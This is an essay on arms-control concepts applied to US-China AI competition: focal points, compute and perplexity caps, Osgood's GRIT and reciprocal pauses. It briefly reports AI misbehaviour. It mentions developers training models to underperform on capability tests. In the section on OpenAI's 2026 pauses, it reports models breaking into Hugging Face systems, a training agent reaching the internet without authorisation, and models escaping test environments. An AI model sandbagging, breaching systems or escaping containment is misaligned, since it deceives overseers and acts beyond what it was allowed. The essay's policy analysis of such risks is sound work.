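Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City, with no agreed place or time and no way to communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth was no better than many other places, but each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. Focal points depend on a shared background. People from New Haven arrived at Grand Central by train, and visitors from elsewhere might have chosen the Empire State Building.

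Enemies can find focal points too. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War and never used it against each other in battle. "No gas" was a rule that both could reach without discussion. With a looser rule, such as gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, neither side could have been confident that the other had the same exception in mind. Schelling made the same argument about nuclear weapons. A small nuclear weapon can do less damage than a large conventional raid, so the boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons is a matter of convention, but once a war has crossed it there is no equally obvious place to stop.

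### Why small breaches go unanswered

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the size of training runs and, as in the earlier examples, a permanent return to racing would leave each side 40 points worse off. China then exceeds the cap by a few percent. The United States loses 1 point in total, so it tolerates the breach. It would lose another point from the next small breach and have the same reason to tolerate it. If it judged each breach by itself, it would tolerate about forty before racing looked equally attractive.

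Washington would do better to respond early, but no particular step is the obvious one to respond to. Beijing could also blame each excess on measurement error. Under a complete ban, the first step is already a breach, and a government that ignores it is visibly giving up the ban.

Nuclear test bans show the difference between a clear limit and one that is hard to check. The 1963 treaty banned all tests in the atmosphere, and neither superpower exploded a weapon above ground again, though radioactive debris from some underground tests drifted abroad. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said Moscow had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists thought the American method overestimated the size of Soviet explosions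 because the rock at the two countries' test sites differed.

President Obama's warning to Syria in 2012 had a similar weakness. He said the United States would reconsider its position if it saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving or in use. By June 2013, the White House had concluded that Syrian forces had used them several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people, and it responded with military aid to the rebels. In August a much larger attack near Damascus killed hundreds. A warning against any movement or use might not have deterred the Syrian government, but it would have made the earlier attacks harder to overlook.

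A clear rule can still fail if nobody can check compliance, as the ban on biological weapons did. People also dispute what even a simple rule like "no gas" covers. The United States used tear gas in Vietnam and maintained that the ban on chemical warfare did not apply to it.

### Testing the candidate lines for AI

A good limit is obvious enough that both sides know where it is without argument, and each side can tell when the other crosses it. It should also be hard to approach in small steps, and close enough to the real danger that keeping to it makes both countries safer. None of the main proposals for AI does well on all four criteria.

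| Line | Conspicuous? | Observable? | Hard to approach by small steps? | Close to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | somewhat, if the number is round | fairly well at known sites | no | less so every year |
| Cap on chip clusters | somewhat | well for large clusters, poorly for small ones | no, since owners can split clusters up | only indirectly |
| Capability score | no | only with access to the model | no | yes, if the tests are good |
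| Ban on automated AI research | no, because companies already do it | poorly | no | yes |
| Ban on superintelligence | in words | perhaps only once it is too late | no | yes |
| Human control of nuclear launch | yes | poorly | only partly | yes for accidental nuclear war, no for an AI race |

**Nuclear launch.** The understanding that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 is the closest AI equivalent to the "no gas" limit, because it leaves the final decision entirely to humans. But AI could still analyse the warning data, rank the options and draft the order. A president who had only minutes to decide and always accepted the AI's advice would be following the rule in form only. Outsiders also cannot inspect either country's command systems.

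"Superintelligence" is a memorable term but a poor boundary, because each new model is only a little better than the last, and a system that outperforms people in most fields may still fall short of the definition. The Trump administration's habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" makes the term even less useful.

**Automated AI research.** "No gas" worked partly because the armies were not using gas when the war began. AI already does much of the research at leading companies, so a complete ban would require them to give up something they use every day. Any other limit would be a matter of degree. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Such figures would help regulators, but if Washington proposed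 limiting AI to 50 percent of the research, Beijing would have no special reason to settle on the same number or to count the work in the same way.

**Capability scores.** A limit on what models can do would target the danger more directly than a limit on chips. However, Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a true scale, like degrees Celsius, on which each extra point means the same improvement, so negotiators could not easily tell how much a five-point concession was worth. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Developers once used low scores to show that a model was not dangerous, until models began to reach the top of the tests (*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, 2026). A developer under a cap might also train its model to score badly on purpose.

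### The numbers in the draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the steps that lead to superintelligence. It measures training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | no approval or monitoring |
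| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | the treaty's authorities must approve and monitor it |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents together | only in monitored facilities |

The treaty sets the ban low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and the institute considers a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. Some fairly strong models used only slightly more training compute than the limit. The institute's 2026 version puts the figure at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models, since the ban covers only new training.

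The chip limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second and the developer used half of that capacity, the cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but need four years to reach 10^24. A small company could therefore break the monitoring rule with permitted hardware, but it would struggle to break the ban.

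This part of the treaty also replaces a rule that allows "some" with one closer to "none". Inspectors who find a large undeclared cluster don't have to work out what its chips were computing, because the cluster itself is a breach. A cheat could still slightly exceed the limit by running 17 chips, but that is far fewer than frontier AI development uses.

A low limit on training compute has a similar benefit. If the frontier is at 10^26 FLOP and the ban starts at 10^24, a run that exceeds the limit by 10 percent creates no new danger. The hundredfold gap gives the other side time to argue, inspect and respond, as long as the gap lasts.

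### How a fixed compute cap decays

The gap shrinks as algorithms and data improve. The draft treaty relies on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 216-fold in three years.

| Years after signing | What a 10^24 run is worth in FLOP at signing, with a 3× yearly gain | The same with a 6× gain | Cap that would hold capability steady with a 6× gain |
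|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

After three years at the higher rate, a developer could stay within the cap and train a model that would have taken 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP when the treaty began. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the cap would by then allow models as strong as those. To hold capability steady, the two governments would have had to lower the cap to less than half the level at which the treaty begins monitoring.

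The chip limit would also have to shrink, from sixteen H100s to less than one within three years at the lower rate and within two years at the higher one. The institute concedes that monitoring could work for only a few years at this pace before ordinary computers became dangerous. Progress can also jump with little warning. The institute cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2.

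For this reason the draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. If that worked, the cap would weaken much more slowly than the table shows. But small experiments are much harder to detect than large training runs, so the cap's durability would depend on a rule that is harder to verify than the cap itself. The cap may also weaken more slowly than the table shows because some methods help only in very large runs, which the treaty would ban. However, AI systems now do some of the research on algorithms, which could push the rate of progress above sixfold.

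American regulation has already had to deal with this decay. When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report of remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He warned that the higher threshold alone could miss some capable models.

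McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing Anthropic used. Such errors matter for another possible focal point, a freeze at the size of the largest run so far. That limit is easy to understand, but developers usually keep these figures secret, so Washington and Beijing might have very different ideas of how large that run was. Even Anthropic's statement doesn't establish the size of its largest runs. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that "most" models is consistent with the largest ones having used more than 10^26.

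The user who began that discussion saw a threat to Plan A, which lets developers publish their algorithms on the assumption that monitors can watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing power than outsiders thought, clusters too small for the monitors to find become dangerous sooner.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A limit on the result of training would not weaken as training became more efficient. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability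 of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would forbid developers to train a model whose perplexity is below a certain value.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) publishes OpenAI's record even though this helps competitors see where the company stands. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

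On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal is also addressed to companies. Two governments could use the same measure, but they would have to answer all three questions first.

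Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but objected to relying on loss alone, first because loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

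OpenAI's record supports Kaplan here. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress made in that period.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit would still allow, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held under a limit, three years would yield roughly 19 months of progress at the usual pace. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to the leading companies' closed models, especially if the limit pushed all their effort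 into later training.

Kaplan also objects that companies that could not improve pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also thinks developers could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity as soon as a Z appeared in the test, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick. It would be harder to judge a developer who divided text into tokens in a new way, or trained the model on something other than predicting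 the next token, because those changes might have an innocent purpose. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. That access would be among the hardest for Washington and Beijing to give each other.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, because it would gain some time and could improve with experience. They think a third party could build a shared test to make companies' figures comparable. That seems right among cooperative companies. Between rival states, a limit on loss looks weaker than a compute cap as the first limit, since an inspector can count chips without understanding how a model works. It would be more useful as a second check on declared models, because it could show that a compute cap had become too loose. Kaplan would add measures of overall capability after training, the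 ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Revising a line without losing it

Renegotiating a compute cap every year as algorithms improved would reopen the question of which side it favours, and the cap would stop being a focal point. If both governments came to think of 10^24 as "this year's figure", a run of 1.2 × 10^24 might look like an early start on next year's.

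The treaty could avoid some of the bargaining with an automatic formula that divides the cap each year by the measured gain in efficiency. However, published estimates of that gain already range from threefold to sixfold, and the best evidence is held by companies that would be subject to the cap. Disagreements about compliance would therefore become arguments over statistics, much like the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit.

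A fixed schedule would be cruder but probably easier to keep. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, it improves tenfold in a little over 15 months, so the cap could drop from 10^24 to 10^23 and then to 10^22 at 15-month intervals. Everyone could remember the numbers and dates, and each step would take effect unless both governments agreed to stop it. If efficiency instead rose threefold a year, the cap would be about six times too strict after two steps, and if it rose tenfold, about three times too loose. Companies would also rush to finish large runs before each deadline, and the last step would bring many ordinary research projects under the ban.

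The draft treaty lets its members change the thresholds later, and its executive council would begin with only the United States and China. That makes revision quick but also lets either country block it. If the cap tightened on an automatic schedule, the side that wanted to keep the looser cap would have to seek a change. The rule that every large cluster must be declared can keep the same wording whatever happens to the cap, although the size that counts as "large" would have to fall as the cap does.

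## Unilateral first steps that invite a response

Washington and Beijing might both see where a limit should lie but not trust each other enough to sign an agreement. One of them could then begin alone, with a step small enough to be safe even if the other ignored it. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood developed a method for this, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT).

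### Osgood's rules

Suppose the United States used GRIT for AI and began by switching off one large data centre for 60 days. It would announce the site and dates beforehand so that Beijing could watch the shutdown and know it was deliberate. It would then carry out the shutdown on schedule, even if China had said nothing or mocked the offer, because otherwise Beijing would have no reason to believe the next announcement.

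The announcement would invite China to respond without demanding a particular reply, because China might have no comparable data centre to spare and its leaders could accept an invitation more easily than a demand. The United States would also keep its ability to retaliate, so it could not begin with a step that would leave it exposed. If China used the 60 days to speed up, the United States could restart the data centre and respond in proportion.

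If China matched the shutdown, Washington could offer something larger next. If China stayed silent, Washington could take a few more small steps but would not make them larger. A suspicious rival may need to see several such steps before it takes any of them seriously.

*Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) compares GRIT with two other ways to begin reciprocal restraint. In tit for tat, the initiator takes one step and waits. In conditional reciprocity, the initiator acts only if the rival does something specific in return, which protects the initiator better but does less to change how the rival sees it.

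Osgood himself became more cautious. The arms control researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that his 1980 version of the rules put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator. She also cites Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who matched the small steps will still be trustworthy when the stakes are higher.

### Why the first step has to cost something

A first step reassures a rival only if a state that planned to exploit the rival would not have taken it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a model around this idea in 2000 and developed it in a 2005 book. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out the idea with two types of state.

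| Payoff | Security seeker | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| T (breaching alone) | 1 | 2 |
| C (mutual restraint) | 2 | 1 |
| R (mutual racing) | 0 | 0 |
| S (restraining alone) | −1 | −1 |

The security seeker has the preferences of a trust dilemma, and the exploiter has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. Each country knows its own type but not the other's. They play two rounds, and the first-round payoffs are α times the second-round payoffs.

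Suppose each country thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is a security seeker. With only one round, a security seeker would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other is one too before restraining itself, so two security seekers would race. An earlier round can prevent this if each country takes restraint in that round as proof that the other is a security seeker.

At α = 1, a security seeker that restrains itself can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 in the first round and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in the second, for a total of 0.5. If it raced at once, it would get only 0.3. An exploiter that pretended to be a security seeker would get −0.4 and then 0.6, for a total of 0.2, but it would get 0.6 by racing at once. Therefore, only the security seeker restrains itself.

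| α | Security seeker: restrain / race | Exploiter: restrain / race | What the first round reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 / 0.06 | 0.52 / 0.12 | little, because exploiters would restrain themselves too |
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.60 | which type each country is |
| 3 | 0.30 / 0.90 | −0.60 / 1.80 | nothing, because nobody takes the risk |

With these payoffs and a level of trust *t* below one half, the first round separates the types when α is between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). That range is 0.6 to 1.5 at 30 percent trust, but only 0.20 to 0.25 at 10 percent. Kydd concluded that security seekers can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. But governments with very little trust would have to judge the size of that step almost exactly, without knowing each other's payoffs.

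### What happened in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all students, who played for small sums of money. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, security seekers made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85 percent, but fewer of them cooperated first. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd had predicted.

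Trust mattered more than the model predicts, though. When players knew there was only a one in three chance that the other player was a security seeker, pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested GRIT in experiments from the 1970s onwards. Participants typically played a prisoner's dilemma against a partner who secretly followed a script. They cooperated more when the partner announced cooperative moves and then made them, and GRIT often did better than tit for tat, even with competitive players. These results support GRIT's rules about announcing a step and keeping to it. But the scripted partner had no domestic opponents to accuse it of weakness, and none of the experiments put anyone's security at risk.

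### Kennedy's speech and what followed

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy called for relaxing tensions in a speech at American University in Washington. He said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and five days later Nikita Khrushchev welcomed it and said the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. That summer the two governments agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning tests above ground. In October, Kennedy approved a sale of wheat to the Soviet Union.

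The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article and read it as evidence that small gestures can start a series of matching moves. He admitted that the first gestures required little sacrifice, because the United States had recently finished a large series of tests and production of the Soviet bombers was probably nearing its end anyway.

Critics can point to other causes, since the missile crisis had frightened both leaders and they had already agreed to hold test ban talks in Moscow before Kennedy spoke. Bunn and Holloway classify his test halt as conditional reciprocity because it depended on Soviet behaviour, though they find the speech GRIT-like in its aim. They also believe that secret talks came before all the successful conditional steps of the 1960s. Bidgood found a copy of Osgood's book in Kennedy's papers, but a man in Michigan had sent it to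 Kennedy, and its presence doesn't show that he read it.

The speech probably made agreement easier between leaders who already wanted it. Further private talks led both sides to cut planned production of nuclear material and withdraw some troops from Germany. The exchange faded after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964 and the Vietnam War escalated.

### Two halts in nuclear testing

An earlier halt had lasted almost three years. Khrushchev suspended Soviet tests in March 1958 and reserved the right to resume if others did not follow. The United States and Britain first completed their own tests, and the Soviet Union briefly resumed, but by early November all three had stopped. They meant the pause to help them negotiate a permanent ban, but the talks stalled over inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume. France, which had never joined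 the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a huge series of nuclear tests it had prepared in secret. It cited the French tests as a justification. The United States resumed testing two weeks later. Each side could detect the other's large explosions, but not its preparations to resume testing.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests again in August 1985 and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda, according to Time, which called the freeze "rather self-serving". American officials said the Soviet Union had just completed a busy round of tests, so it gave up little at first by pausing. They showed more interest that December, when Gorbachev offered to admit inspectors, but the United States still did not join.

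Gorbachev kept extending the halt, which made it a greater sacrifice. In August 1986 he prolonged it to the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times article *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported a State Department spokesman's reply that a moratorium was "not in our security interests". FBIS (1986), the American government's foreign media monitoring service, judged that the extension seemed aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. That December, Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986) proposed to the Soviet leadership that testing resume after the first American test of 1987. Both countries tested in February of that year.

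A first step cannot break a deadlock if the other side would reject restraint whatever its rival did. Gorbachev had followed most of Osgood's rules, but the Reagan administration wanted to test new weapons regardless of what Moscow did.

A Soviet pause in testing anti-satellite weapons did better in the same years because Congress wanted to match it. Reagan responded with an American test in 1985, but in 1986 Congress cut off money for further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not resume testing. According to Bunn and Holloway, Congress kept some form of this restriction until 1995.

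### The withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of short-range nuclear weapons were spread across its republics. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons and remove them from surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store over 1,000 others. He also took long-range bombers off alert.

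Bush invited Gorbachev to respond but did not make these moves conditional on a reply. He needed no Senate vote, and he could have reversed the withdrawals if Moscow had exploited them. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced larger cuts. Bunn and Holloway report that the Soviets expected to withdraw more than 10,000 weapons and took about 500 long-range missiles off alert.

The two leaders moved so fast partly because they both wanted to get the Soviet weapons to safety. Moving fast meant weaker verification, and neither side could confirm how many warheads the other had destroyed.

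### What separates the successes from the failures

The size of a unilateral concession does not by itself explain whether the other side reciprocates. Between 1953 and 1961, Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration attributed the cuts to economic need, said they mattered little in the nuclear age, and made none in return. Khrushchev also boasted of his missiles and promised to bury capitalism, which made the cuts look less friendly.

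In December 1988, Gorbachev announced a much smaller reduction, of 500,000 troops. But it included six tank divisions and 5,000 tanks in Eastern Europe, the forces best placed for a surprise attack on NATO. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said the threat of such an attack would practically disappear if the Soviet Union carried out the plan. In Kydd's terms, an exploiter would have given up much more by taking this step than a security seeker would. Bunn and Holloway credit the reduction with more important long-term results than any other unilateral step they studied.

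It was also dangerous for Gorbachev. NATO responded slowly, Soviet generals complained that they had given up too much, and many who agreed supported the coup against him. A leader who fears such critics has good reason to arrange a response from the other side privately before acting, or to demand one openly.

Statistical studies that Bunn and Holloway cite found GRIT more effective than tit for tat, apparently because a single gesture without a request is easy for a bureaucracy to ignore. Yet most of the steps that rivals matched between 1957 and 1972 were conditional. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a drawback of strict exchange, which encourages cooperation in the short term but can hinder long-term trust. A state that knows each concession will earn an immediate reward has a reason to make concessions whatever it intends to do later.

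These cases differ most clearly in whether the receiving side already wanted mutual restraint. However, there are few cases, and relations were already improving before the steps of 1988 and 1991, so the improvement may have led to those steps as much as it resulted from them.

### First steps for AI

A first step towards AI restraint has to be visible to a suspicious rival, which favours steps involving hardware over software. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) points out that Moscow could see American forces stand down after the Cuban missile crisis, whereas most cyber capabilities need no visible preparation and give no sign when a state lowers its readiness. A decision to stop working on an algorithm is similarly hard to see. The table lists four steps either country could try, in rough order of cost.

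| Step | What the rival could check | How quickly the initiator could reverse it | Would an exploiter take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish methods for testing models | the published methods | it could not, but the loss is small | yes |
| Switch off a named data centre for 60 days | satellite images of its heat and cooling | within days | probably, if other sites could do the work |
| Move a large stock of chips to a third country and use them remotely | the host's count of the chips | weeks or months | less readily, since the host could seize them |
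| Delay the next frontier training run for six months, with inspectors at all known large sites | inspectors' reports | within days, though it would not recover the lost time | least readily, since delay threatens its lead |

If China switched off 10,000 H100-equivalents, that would be less than 0.4 percent of the roughly 2.8 million it probably has. A government planning to exploit the other side's restraint could easily give up that much, so the shutdown would be weak evidence of China's intentions. It could still show whether the two governments can announce a step, observe it and answer it, which they would need to know before trying anything larger. A six-month delay would be much stronger evidence of intentions, but it could be ruinous for the side that delayed if superintelligence were close and the other side had a hidden project.

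### Promising not to use AI for domination

The United States could also try to reassure China about how it would use powerful AI, without slowing development. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might show that it would not threaten another country's survival even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The paper calls this "restraint", though it limits the use of AI rather than its development. The aim is to make China less likely to start a war to stop American AI projects.

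Simply spending money on a gesture would not work in a simplified version of their model. Suppose such a war would set the United States back 20 points, and dominating China would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a peaceful one. If a gesture costing 10 would prevent the war, the peaceful government would pay for it. The aggressive one would pay even more willingly, because it could then dominate China and come out 90 points ahead. The gesture would therefore not help China tell which kind of government it faced. A penalty of 110 that applied only if the United States tried to dominate China would remove the incentive, but there is no obvious way to impose it on a country with a decisive advantage.

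Patell and Guest describe two underlying obstacles. First, AI might make the United States so powerful and rich that penalties which look severe today would become trivial. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may become more aggressive once they could dominate others. A sincere promise from the current president would not solve either problem.

They suggest combining several weaker measures:

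- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave.
- The Pentagon could report more fully to Congress on secret weapons derived from AI.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike.

Each of these steps has gaps. Training does not reliably make a model follow its instructions, and anyone who has its weights (the numbers that make up the model) can cheaply undo much of that training. An earlier war powers bill covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" for more than a week, which might exclude a short attack by machines. New rules for AI weapons could also convince Beijing that such weapons were about to appear.

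A bolder proposal is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American developers could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and that an aggressive American government might take the chips back by force.

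A strong argument for unilateral first steps is that they could help even if China remains uncertain of American intentions. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use it against China. The combined risk would be 12.5 percent. Measures that halved the third probability would reduce the combined risk to about 6 percent, which might be enough to make war look like the worse choice.

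### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice paused some of its frontier training in 2026. It disclosed the first pause, which halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. That pause came after OpenAI's models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and after early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a way onto the internet that OpenAI had not authorised. The company announced a second pause on 25 September.

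| Osgood's condition | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the step first | no, OpenAI reported it afterwards | no, OpenAI announced it once it had begun |
| Carry it out on a published schedule | no | no, the end depended on new safeguards |
| Invite a reply | no | not in the announcement |
| Keep the ability to respond | yes | yes, OpenAI could resume at any time |
| Enlarge the step because the last was matched | does not apply | no, a new incident caused it |

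Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The nearest thing to an invitation came in September, when Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Anthropic did freeze parts of its own training and suspend non-essential runs (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, 2026). But it did so after its own models had escaped their test environments, so this was not a reply to OpenAI either.

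The pauses also fail Kydd's test as signals of good intentions. OpenAI said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but a company that feared losing control of its models would accept that burden whether or not it wanted to dominate its rivals. A Chinese official could reasonably infer instead that the danger is serious enough to make a leading developer stop. That inference would lower the expected gain from racing alone (T), which might help more than a friendly gesture.

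Trump undercut any friendlier reading of the pause by saying that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. 罗 (2026), in the Beijing News commentary *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, accepted that the incidents were real and the pause justified, but noted that the companies calling for a slowdown were the ones in the lead. Eisenhower's officials had been just as suspicious of Khrushchev's motives.

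OpenAI expects to pause again. To make the next pause a first step in Osgood's sense, it would have to announce the dates in advance, let inspectors Beijing trusts confirm that training had stopped, and invite Chinese developers to respond. Washington would have to support the invitation, because Beijing has little reason to answer a company whose government has promised to keep racing.

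## Agreements between a leader and a follower

The United States is ahead of China in AI, so the same limit would affect them differently. If both froze development today, China would have to accept second place for as long as the freeze lasted. If the United States slowed down alone, China could catch up. A six-month American halt would cut a seven-month lead to one month if China kept its usual pace, though China might also slow down because it would have fewer American advances to copy. The follower might even overtake a paused leader, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

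### The size of the American lead

Even Chinese state media put China slightly behind. Estimates of the gap differ mainly because they compare different things. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), ran a suite of tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), measured hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this also roughly compares the two countries.

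| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI, in Clark | two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
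| *How far behind are open models?* | open and closed models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open and closed models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The gap is probably larger on private tests because developers cannot train their models for questions they have not seen. A single release can also mislead. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

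China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between US and Chinese AI at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. Even a gap that small could take several months to close, and it may now be growing again. In November, Dan Wang estimated the lag at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the upper end at nine months.

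The American lead in computing is much larger. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China according to Wang, and about nine times as much according to Parrack (2026) in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* David Feith, who supports export controls, writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main supplier, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

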